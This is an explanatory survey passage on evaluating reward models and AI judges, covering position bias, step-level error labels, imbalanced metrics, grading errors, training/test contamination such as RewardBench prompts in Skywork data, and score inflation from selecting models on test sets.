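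The order in which judges read two answers can sway them, so Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge gets the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that flips a coin at each showing gets 25%, while a guessing reward model gets 50% because reward models score each answer separately. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0%. Mistral 7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 showings and scored 7.4%.

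When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a verdict without an explanation, it scored 50.9%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. Random guessing would give a reward model about 50%, but it would give a judge only about 25%, because inconsistent choices count as errors. Ties and unreadable verdicts also count as errors, so scores below 50% in their table don't necessarily mean that a judge is worse than chance.

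GPT-4o wrote all the answers in the standard JudgeBench, which puts it at a disadvantage when it is compared with other judges. To measure this, the researchers built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. Claude's pairs were harder in general, since GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on them than on its own (53.9% against 56.6%). But Claude's much larger drop suggests that models have particular trouble with their own mistakes.

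The benchmark is also small. Four of the five reward models in the paper scored exactly 50% on coding, but that part has only 42 pairs, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge part to 770 pairs, the ranking of six judges stayed the same, although some scores moved by more than 4 points.

### Labels for each step

A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can detect such faults, using 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Experts marked the first wrong step in each. The problems come from the test sets of four public datasets. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and another Qwen model divided them into steps of similar scope.

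One problem asks for a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solution correctly subtracts 360 to get $\cos 208^\circ$, but then claims that this equals $\cos(180^\circ - 208^\circ)$, which has the wrong sign. The label for this solution is 2, because the mistake is in the third step and steps are numbered from zero. Solutions without a mistake have the label −1. Zheng and colleagues mark only the first error because later steps are hard to judge when they may be valid algebra applied to a wrong number.

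ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult the reference solutions. Three of them marked each solution, and the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed. Annotators disagreed more often about solutions with errors. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three agreed on 80% of the error-free solutions kept in the benchmark but on only 48% of the faulty ones. ProcessBench therefore has reliable labels but few disputed cases, so a verifier will probably do worse on unfiltered solutions.

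| Source of problems | Solutions | Solutions with an error | Share of right final answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 400 | 207 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 51.8% |

Half the solutions from each source have the right final answer, but on Omni-MATH more than half of these contain a mistake. A benchmark that grades only final answers would label those flawed solutions correct. A verifier that caught the mistakes would lose points for rejecting them, while one that checked only the final answer would score well.

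Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models available in 2024 did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These models did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step, and worse than a model the researchers had trained on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels for solutions to MATH problems.

A second step-level benchmark, *PRMBench* (2025), sorts its tests into simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that it has more than 6,000 problems with 80,000 step labels. PRMBench is built from PRM800K, which many developers use for training, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) left models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench evaluation. ProcessBench's MATH problems may also appear in PRM800K, but with different solutions.

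### Comparing an answer with a reference

A verifier's task is easier if it has the reference answer, because it only has to decide whether a response agrees with it. This can still be difficult. If the reference is 1/2, a verifier should accept 0.5 and 50%. If the reference is $x^2 - 1$, it should accept $(x-1)(x+1)$. A program that compares characters would reject all of these.

*VerifyBench* (2025) tests such reference-based verifiers. It has a standard and a hard version, both with four types of answer: numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and strings of text. Each answer is labelled correct or incorrect, and a verifier's verdict is right if it matches the label. The paper also tests models without the reference, and concludes that the reference is important for verification.

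Researchers also use reference-based verifiers to build other benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to sort solutions by final answer before the experts saw them, and Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check their grades. A weak verifier can introduce wrong labels, so people rechecked every mathematics item in RewardBench 2.

### When most answers are correct

A benchmark made of pairs has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but one made of single answers may not. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate. A verifier that accepts 800 of the correct answers and rejects 80 of the incorrect ones is only 88% accurate, but it is far more useful because it catches most of the incorrect answers.

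| Measure | Accepts everything | Rejects 80 of the 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| F1 for correct answers | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| F1 for incorrect answers | 0% | 57.1% |
| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 0% | 84.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares. Write $a_+$ for the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and $a_-$ for the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Then

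$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_+ + a_-}{2}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $a_+ = 1$ and $a_- = 0$, so it gets 50% however many of the answers are correct.

F1 is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If "correct" is the class of interest, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. As the table shows, this version of F1 still favours the verifier that accepts everything. Computing F1 for the incorrect answers reveals that this verifier rejects none of them. A paper that reports F1 for unbalanced labels should state which class the score is for.

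ProcessBench uses the name F1 for something else, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_+\,a_-}{a_+ + a_-}$$

For ProcessBench, $a_-$ counts a faulty solution only if the model identifies the first wrong step. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values and is zero if either is zero, so a model scores zero if it approves every solution or flags an error in every one.

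All of these measures require each answer to be judged correct or incorrect, so a verifier that gives scores also needs a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. In PPE, Frick and colleagues rescale the 32 scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before they compute the AUC. This makes different prompts comparable, but a high AUC is then no evidence that one fixed threshold on the original scores would work for every prompt.

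Frick and colleagues also checked which measures predict the results of training. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes on the copies' answers from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Among the correctness measures, AUC and pairwise accuracy tracked the votes best. The evidence is limited because the test covered only nine reward models, and there were clear exceptions. For example, InternLM2-20B-Reward had a higher average pairwise accuracy than its 7B version (63% against 60%), but the language model trained with the 7B version did better in the votes.

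### When the grader is wrong

Even when the correct answer to a question is known, a response can be mislabeled if the grading program fails to find the answer in its text. For JudgeBench's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o had to write its chosen letter five times, and the program looked for five identical capitals. On a question about which muscle moves the jaw to the right, GPT-4o chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", so the program found no answer and marked it wrong. Tan and colleagues caught such cases by having GPT-4o mini grade the answers as well. They dropped any answer on which it and the program disagreed, about 2.3% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro answers.

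Choosing questions with mixed results can multiply an error rate as low as 2%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions, answers each one five times, and garbles the format of 2% of its answers. About 96 of these questions will then seem to have both right and wrong answers. If the model truly gives mixed answers to another 300, about a quarter of the questions available for pairs will be there only because of a formatting slip. PPE's limits offer some protection, since at least four of a question's 32 answers would have to be misgraded for it to be wrongly included. If slips are independent, that will happen to fewer than 1% of the questions the model always gets right. The limits won't help if a model consistently uses a format the program can't read.

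Unit tests can have the opposite problem and pass an incorrect program. The median program from earlier, for example, fails on lists with an even number of entries. If every test uses a list with an odd number of entries, the program passes, the benchmark labels it correct, and a verifier that spots the bug loses a point.

Grading errors are separate from leakage, since they can occur in a new benchmark that no developer has seen. But the two can combine if a developer tunes a verifier on the labels and the verifier learns to reproduce the grader's mistakes.

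### Knowing the answer without checking it

PPE's questions and JudgeBench's knowledge questions come from some of the best-known public tests of language models. The researchers generated new responses to be judged, but the questions and their reference answers were already online, so they may be in the training data of a judge's base model. If the question about the jaw is there, the judge may have memorized the answer, the left lateral pterygoid, and may prefer whichever response ends with it, without working through the anatomy. One memorized answer can help with all 32 responses to a PPE prompt. Searching the training data for the responses would not detect this problem, because only the questions and reference answers were already online.

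A judge can legitimately solve a problem itself and then compare results. In most of their tests, Tan and colleagues prompted the judge to write its own answer first. But when a label is based only on the final answer, a judge that remembers the answer to a published question gets the same credit as one that solves it, even though remembering that answer doesn't help with new questions.

Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved JudgeBench's questions with how well they judged the pairs. Overall, the two scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. They conclude that the ability to judge an answer is highly correlated with the ability to solve the problem. The comparison covers only four models, and the filter kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong,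 which pushes its solving score towards the middle. Still, the result is roughly what you would expect if judges mostly prefer the response that agrees with their own answer.

The results by subject fit this explanation. All four models were better at judging than solving in mathematics, but the reverse was true in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.1% at solving and 64.3% at judging. A judge can easily compare two final numbers, but two correct programs may look quite different, so having written one helps less in assessing another. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than faults in code. Their data can't separate the two explanations. *S2J* (2025) studies the gap between solving and judging in reward models that write out their judgments.

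Step labels make memorized answers much less useful. Suppose a verifier has memorized every final answer in Omni-MATH but can't follow the reasoning. It accepts all 241 error-free solutions, but also the 259 that reach the right answer with flawed reasoning. It detects that the other 500 contain an error, but has to guess at which step. If one guess in five is right, it locates 100 of the 759 errors, and its ProcessBench F1 is 23%. If the benchmark tested only whether a solution contained an error, the same verifier would be right 74% of the time. Reference-based benchmarks such as VerifyBench also reduce the advantage of memorization, by giving every verifier the answer.

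*JudgeProfile* (2026) gives JudgeBench scores for several recent judges, the highest being 93.5% for Kimi K3. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 154, so they almost certainly cover only the knowledge part. On that part, the best judge in Tan and colleagues' paper, o3-mini, scored 67.5%. The two papers may have used different prompts and scoring rules, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 26-point rise. Newer models may reason better or know more, and the MMLU-Pro answers have also had more time to enter their training data. One way to separate these causes is to alter the questions so that a remembered answer becomes wrong.

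## Overlap between training data and test items

A reward model can learn more from its training data than a question's final answer. The data may contain a test item's prompt, answers, or label, or only something similar. The earlier hypothetical pair of median programs shows how much each kind of overlap reveals.

| Kind of overlap | What the training data contain | What the reward model can learn |
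|---|---|---|
| Same prompt only | The request for a median function, with two other programs | What a good answer to this request looks like |
| Same prompt and answers | Both programs, with nothing to say which is better | Familiarity with both texts |
| Same pair with its label | Both programs, with the correct one marked as chosen | The test answer |
| Paraphrase | A request for "the middle value", with the variables in both programs renamed | Nearly as much as from the original |
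| Same source | Other pairs of programs by the same benchmark builders | The builders' habits |

How much a shared prompt helps depends on the subject. A shared mathematics problem can reveal the final answer. If the prompt is a dangerous request and the preferred response in the training data is a refusal, the model has learned everything that RewardBench's Safety section tests with that prompt. For an open-ended request such as a poem, seeing two other poems does little to help the model judge which of the test poems is better. A shared prompt can even lower the score if the training label rewards something the benchmark penalizes.

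### Training on the same source

When a dataset has official training and test splits, a reward model can be trained on one and tested on the other, so its training data and test items come from the same source. UltraRM-13b and PairRM had this advantage over the Starling models on RewardBench's Prior Sets. The scores that Lambert and colleagues report for each dataset give a rough idea of how much it helped.

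| Reward model | Matching training splits | Anthropic helpfulness | Stanford Human Preferences | OpenAI summaries | RewardBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13b | Yes | 66.9 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| PairRM | Yes | 64.8 | 58.7 | 71.2 | 49.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | No | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 88.5 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | No | 63.6 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 58.0 |

PairRM has 400 million parameters and does no better than guessing on Reasoning, yet on summaries it beats the 34-billion-parameter Starling model by 6.6 points and GPT-4 Turbo by 3.1. Training on the same source probably explains much of that lead. But PairRM is the weakest of the four on Stanford's data despite having trained on it, and the two groups barely differ on helpfulness. The models also differ in size, base model and training method, so the table can't isolate the effect of shared training data.

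The three-billion-parameter model hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, whose name suggests it was trained on Anthropic's data, has the highest helpfulness score of all the models tested, at 75.7%, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. It scores only 32.8% on Reasoning. Its helpfulness score is above the 60–70% ceiling that Lambert and colleagues cite for such datasets. A model can exceed that ceiling by learning the habits of one group of labellers. Its score is then a fair measure of how well it predicts those labellers, but overstates how well it judges answers in general.

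A benchmark's official training and test splits can also overlap. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found near copies of 79 MATH test problems, 1.6% of the test set, in the MATH training split. For example, one test problem is to count the three-digit positive integers that are multiples of 11, and one training problem is to count the positive 3-digit numbers divisible by 11.

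Yang and colleagues also found pairs of training and test problems in GSM8K that differ only in names and numbers. In the test problem, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24. In the training problem, Diane will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's when she turns 30. A model that remembered the training problem could reuse its method to solve the test problem, although the remembered final answer would be wrong. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this counts as contamination.

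### How RewardBench prompts reached the Skywork data

The best-documented overlap with a reward-model benchmark involves Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a dataset released in 2024 by the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they selected its 81,973 preference pairs from public datasets and trained two reward models on them, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In October 2024 the larger model was first on the RewardBench leaderboard with 93.8, ahead of a model with 92.7. (Skywork-Reward-V2 is a later series.)

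Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from Magpie, a method for making training data without human prompts. Developers give a chat model only the markup that opens a user's turn. The model writes a request like one a user might make, then answers it. For the datasets Skywork used, the reward model ArmoRM scored five answers to each request, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers.

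Nathan Lambert, the first author of the RewardBench paper, found that many of the requests matched the benchmark, even though a language model had made them up. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, posted under the name natolambert, he traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, the part of the data that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had written. Some of the matches are plainly copies, including a long prompt that begins by proposing a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality and another that tells the model to act as a generator of TikTok advertising keywords.

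Lambert thinks Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 on some of these prompts, so the model reproduced them from memory when it was supposed to generate new ones. Neither he nor Liu and colleagues established this. Llama could have learned the prompts without anyone at Meta using RewardBench, because LLMBar, which supplies most of the Chat Hard section, took some of its prompts from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

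Lambert added a flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the dataset. He also published a cleaned copy without the pairs whose prompts matched. Skywork's own cleaned version, v0.2, removes the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but keeps those from the other sources, and has about 77,000 pairs.

### What the matches count

Lambert's script looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It lists every run of 7 to 13 words in each RewardBench prompt and each Skywork prompt, and reports a match if two prompts have at least one run in common. A longer run always contains a run of seven, so seven shared words are enough. The longer runs only raise the overlap score. If two prompts share one unbroken passage of $L$ words, with $L$ at least 13 and no repeated runs, the score is

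$$\sum_{n=7}^{13}(L-n+1) = 7L-63$$

The three best matches that Lambert lists have scores of 2128, 350 and 294, which correspond to shared passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, all too long to be coincidental.

His counts for the individual subsets add up as follows:

| Part of RewardBench | Items | Matches | Matches as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Code | 984 | 297 | 30% |
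| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Total | 2,985 | 673 | 23% |

In their 2024 paper, Lambert and colleagues warned that developers might train on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data. Those two sources account for only 42 of the 673 matches.

The percentages are upper limits on the share of prompts that matched. The script records each benchmark item's best match in each of six parts of the Skywork data, so it can count the same item up to six times. The 297 code matches may also come from little more than 50 problems, since all six programming languages use the same 164 problems and each has between 44 and 53 matches.

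These figures don't measure leaked labels, because the script doesn't compare answers. A matching mathematics problem doesn't mean the Skywork data contain RewardBench's reference solution or its incorrect one. Llama wrote the answers in the Magpie pairs and ArmoRM labeled them, so most of this overlap is probably limited to the prompts.

Liu and colleagues ran the script on several datasets and also counted the matching prompts on the training side.

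| Training dataset | Matching RewardBench prompts | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K v0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Version 0.2 removed more than 90% of the matching training prompts but only about a third of the benchmark matches. If the team ran the script the same way both times, Magpie Ultra accounts for 213 of the original benchmark matches and the other sources for 460. Magpie Pro, mostly generated by Llama 3.1 70B, may have supplied some of those 460 in the same way. Liu and colleagues call the remaining contamination minor and probably benign. That description fits the training data, where 445 of 77,000 prompts match, better than it fits the benchmark, which has 460 matches in 2,985 items.

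In Magpie Ultra, there were about 23 matching training prompts for every matching benchmark item. Llama may have repeatedly generated the same memorized prompts, or many of its prompts may share a stock phrase with a benchmark item, such as "What is the sum of all possible values of", which could open many competition problems. The totals don't distinguish copied prompts from shared phrases.

### How much the overlap could have added

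The effect of overlap on a score has an upper limit. Let $w$ be a subset's weight in the overall score, $m$ the share of its items that overlap, and $a$ the percentage of those items that the reward model would get right without the overlap. Even if the model then gets every overlapping item right, the overall score rises by no more than

$$w \cdot m \cdot (100-a)$$

If 52% of the mathematics items overlap with the training data and the reward model would have got 90% of those right anyway, the overlap raises its mathematics score by at most 5.2 points. Mathematics is half of the Reasoning section, which has a weight of 1 out of 4.5 in the 2024 overall score, so the overall score rises by at most about 0.6 points.

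If we make the same assumption for every matched item in the table, that each gave away the right answer, the overall score rises by 1.5 points, or by 1.7 in the four-section average that Skywork reported. Both gains are larger than the 27B model's 1.1-point lead on the leaderboard, so the matches could have decided first place.

### Scores after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both reward models on v0.2. Malik and colleagues later tested all four models on RewardBench 2, where most of the prompts came from unreleased conversations.

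| Measure | 27B, v0.1 | 27B, v0.2 | 8B, v0.1 | 8B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 93.8 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 91.4 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 75.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 70.5 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 60.1 |

After the cleaning, both models scored higher on RewardBench and slightly lower on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues write that RewardBench scores rose in every category except Chat, but their table shows this only for the 8B model. The 27B model gained in Chat and lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard.

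These results give no sign that the removed pairs inflated the original scores. If they had, we would expect the opposite pattern, with cleaning lowering scores on RewardBench, where the prompts overlap, and making little difference on RewardBench 2. Reasoning scores should have fallen furthest, because that category had by far the most matches, but they rose for both models. A comparison with Preference 700K also suggests this. That dataset has more matches with RewardBench than Skywork's v0.1, but Llama 3.1 8B scored only 86.9 after training on it.

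The evidence is still thin. Liu and colleagues report one training run for each version, and they also stopped training v0.2 early based on a small validation set, so the data were not the only change. The differences on RewardBench 2 are also small. Sampling error alone gives the 8B model's average a margin of about ±2.4 points, although comparing two models on the same items is somewhat more precise. The 3.3-point drop in Math could mean that the cleaning removed useful mathematics training data, but it amounts to only six of the 183 items.

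Version 0.2 still overlaps with the benchmark, so the comparison is between a training set with more overlap and one with less. Liu and colleagues also trained on a set with no matching prompts and describe the results as virtually identical to those for version 0.2, but they give no figures.

They suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, which would explain why removing them helped. They looked through the matching prompts and found nothing unusual, but left a closer comparison of the answers for later. They also argue that genuine contamination would have raised the v0.1 scores. That is reasonable if the training data contain the test pairs with their labels. But when only the prompts overlap, and another reward model has labelled different answers, the overlap could raise or lower scores. The Skywork results are therefore weak evidence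 about how leaked labels would affect scores.

### What word matching misses and wrongly catches

Searching for shared runs of words is fast and needs no judgement, but it misses some related items and flags some unrelated ones. In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested a search for shared ten-word runs on three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. For each subject, they assembled 100 pairs of prompts in which one was a version of the other and 100 pairs of unrelated prompts. When GPT-4 or a similar model had reworded the questions or translated them into Chinese, the search found none of the related pairs in any subject, giving an F1 of 0.

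Rewording a test question makes it harder to detect in training data, but training on it still inflates scores almost as much as training on the original. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B for 16 passes over reworded test questions, then tested it on the originals.

| Test | Before | After training on reworded test items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| MMLU, reworded in Chinese | 54.8 | 80.9 |
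| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |

The HumanEval score of a related model, CodeLlama 13B, rose from 36.0 to 81.1 after training on rewritten Python solutions, but only to 48.2 after training on translations into C. These experiments show the worst case, because an ordinary training set mixes a few paraphrases with far more other text, and the model may see each paraphrase only once or twice.

Small changes can be enough to avoid a match. If a multiple-choice question has a short stem and short options, reordering the options can break up every long run of words. A very short prompt can't match at all. Lambert's script would miss even an exact copy of "Name a color of the rainbow" because the prompt has only six words.

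False positives often come from boilerplate. One MMLU question asks whether two statements about groups and primes are true, and another asks about groups of order 42. Both end with the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which is enough for a ten-word search to match them. On US history questions, the ten-word search had an F1 of only 0.816 even when the copies were exact. If it found all 100 copies, that score means it also flagged about 45 of the 100 unrelated pairs.

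Lambert's script doesn't compare options, but it can miss differences between mathematics problems. By default, its word counter ignores capitalization, punctuation and anything one character long, including single digits and variables such as x. It would treat "the smallest positive integer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5" and the same phrase with 2 and 7 in place of 3 and 5 as identical. Some of the 233 mathematics matches could therefore be different problems with the same wording.

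Yang and colleagues proposed a slower method. A program finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is a rewording. The method scored at least 0.94 in every condition of the MMLU trial. On real training sets, it flagged matches in MathInstruct for 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems and matches in CodeAlpaca for 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems.

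Those figures depend on which items GPT-4 classified as rewordings. One of the CodeAlpaca matches is an exercise to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which any beginners' course might include. An OpenAI model generated CodeAlpaca, and Yang and colleagues warned that synthetic data could introduce test items unintentionally. Lambert found the same problem in Magpie Ultra about a year later. Skywork cleaned its dataset by matching words, so any reworded RewardBench prompts in Magpie Ultra would still be in v0.2.

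### Base models that already know the test

A developer can search her own preference data for test items, but she usually can't see the training data of the language model her reward model is built from. Any test material that the language model memorized carries over to the reward model.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such memories in four public base models. They gave each model several solved examples and one question from a test, and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same style. Some of these models wrote other questions from the same test, often in their original order, along with the correct answers. One reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from a HumanEval problem.

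The researchers counted a test item only if the model had written the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing and option order, but did not accept paraphrases. None of their 20 benchmarks tests reward models, but several supply questions to benchmarks that do.

| Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | Reward-model benchmarks with questions from this test or its parent dataset |
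|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% | RewardBench |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% | ProcessBench |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | PPE |
| MBPP+ | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | PPE |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | PPE, JudgeBench |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | PPE, ProcessBench |

A model is unlikely to reproduce a long question and its answer exactly unless it has seen them. WinoGrande is the one exception among the 20 tests. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can guess the other, and all four models "reproduced" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test.

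A low percentage is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen a test. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but tests solutions more thoroughly, yet ERNIE's figure for it is only 6.1%, presumably because the reference programs differ. A model may also remember an item without writing it out.

To estimate how much memorization raised the scores, Qin and colleagues recalculated them with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is a lower limit, because a model that can recite a solution might also be able to work it out. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100 to 3.7, which is too low to be a realistic estimate of its programming ability.

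Qin and colleagues did not train any reward models, so their results don't show how much a base model's memorisation adds to a RewardBench score. If the correct program in one of RewardBench's code pairs is HumanEval's own reference solution, a reward model whose base model can reproduce that solution could identify the buggy version just because it differs from the reference.

The Skywork comparison could not have detected this effect, because both versions of the 8B reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If Lambert is right that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on some of RewardBench's prompts, any advantage from that training would be in both scores.

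## Choosing models by their score on the test set

When a developer tries many versions of a reward model and publishes the highest benchmark score, that score is partly due to luck, even if no test items appear in her training data or the base model's. Elementary statistics gives a fair estimate of how much luck raised the score.

### The error in one score

Suppose a reward model would answer a share $p$ of items correctly if the benchmark's builders could go on producing items forever. On a test of $n$ items its score will vary around $p$ with a standard error of

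$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% within two. RewardBench 2 has 160 items for Precise Instruction Following, and most good models get about 40% of them right, so the standard error of their scores is about $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/160}$, or 3.9 points.

The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the plain average of six domain scores. If the errors in the domains are independent, its standard error is

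$$SE_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + \dots + SE_6^2}$$

For the strong reward models in the paper, this comes to about 1.1 points. Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties together have only 445 of the 1,865 items, but they make up half of the score and account for more than 80% of its variance, so a developer who gets a lucky score on RewardBench 2 has usually been lucky in one of those three domains.

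### The best of twenty

If two models are equally good and the developer reports the higher score, that score is too high by an average of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56, standard errors, assuming the scores are independent and have normally distributed errors. This is because the higher of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, and half the difference averages 0.56 standard errors here.

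The same reasoning extends to $k$ models. The highest of $k$ errors is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected size of the highest error, in standard errors, is therefore

$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, d\!\left[\Phi(x)^k\right]$$

| Models tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
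| Expected inflation in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.51 |

The expected inflation grows slowly with the number of models compared, $k$, and never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log k}$ standard errors. Most of the inflation comes from the first few models, and going from 20 models to 100 increases it by only about a third.

The next table applies this to a real set of scores, those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the best reward model that Malik and colleagues trained. The last column gives the expected inflation if a developer had 20 models, all exactly this good and with independent errors, and reported the highest score in that row. (The Ties score is not a simple accuracy, so its row is approximate.)

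| Domain | Items | Score | Standard error | Inflation, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 81.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 41.9 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 86.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 88.3 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Overall | 1,865 | 76.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Here, a 7-point gain in instruction following would be entirely luck, though it would look like a real advance. Two points on the overall score is also more than the gap between first and seventh place in the table of leading models from the paper's earlier version.

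Real candidates are rarely all equally good, and then choosing the highest scorer does find a better model as well as a luckier one. Let the true accuracies vary from model to model with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each score. If both are roughly normal, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of

$$m_k \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

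With 20 models and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1.1 points, the winner's score will be about 2.9 points above the average model's true accuracy. Half of that gap is a real advantage and half is luck. The developer was right to pick this model, but publishing the score she used to choose it would be a mistake.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the models' scores vary by chance independently of one another. Two reward models built from the same base model will get many of the same items right. If the test happens to contain a lot of those items, both scores rise, and picking the higher one adds little inflation. With 20 identical copies, all the scores are the same and selection adds no inflation.

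Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. One can split each error into a part that all the candidates share and a part that belongs to one model. Only the second part affects which model wins, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so for equally good models the inflation becomes

$$m_k \, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

To see how alike real models are, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify what a photograph shows. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% for models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes. The classifiers therefore disagreed on 15% of images instead of 38%. For equally accurate models, the ratio of those two figures equals $1-\rho$, so $\rho$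 is about 0.6 and the inflation is about 63% of what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

If reward models are as similar to each other as these classifiers, the best of 20 would gain about 4.6 points in Precise Instruction Following instead of 7.3, and about 1.3 overall instead of 2.1. Twenty models trained with the same recipe but different seeds are probably more alike than the classifiers, while twenty built from different base models and datasets are probably less alike. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from large automated searches on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, so a search over thousands of settings does not necessarily give thousands of independent chances at a lucky score.

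### When each choice depends on earlier scores

In the examples so far, the developer fixed all her candidates before scoring any of them. In practice, she drops the models that score badly, builds on those that score well, and tests again. This adaptive selection can cause far larger errors. The worst error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen in advance, but it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ when the models are chosen adaptively.

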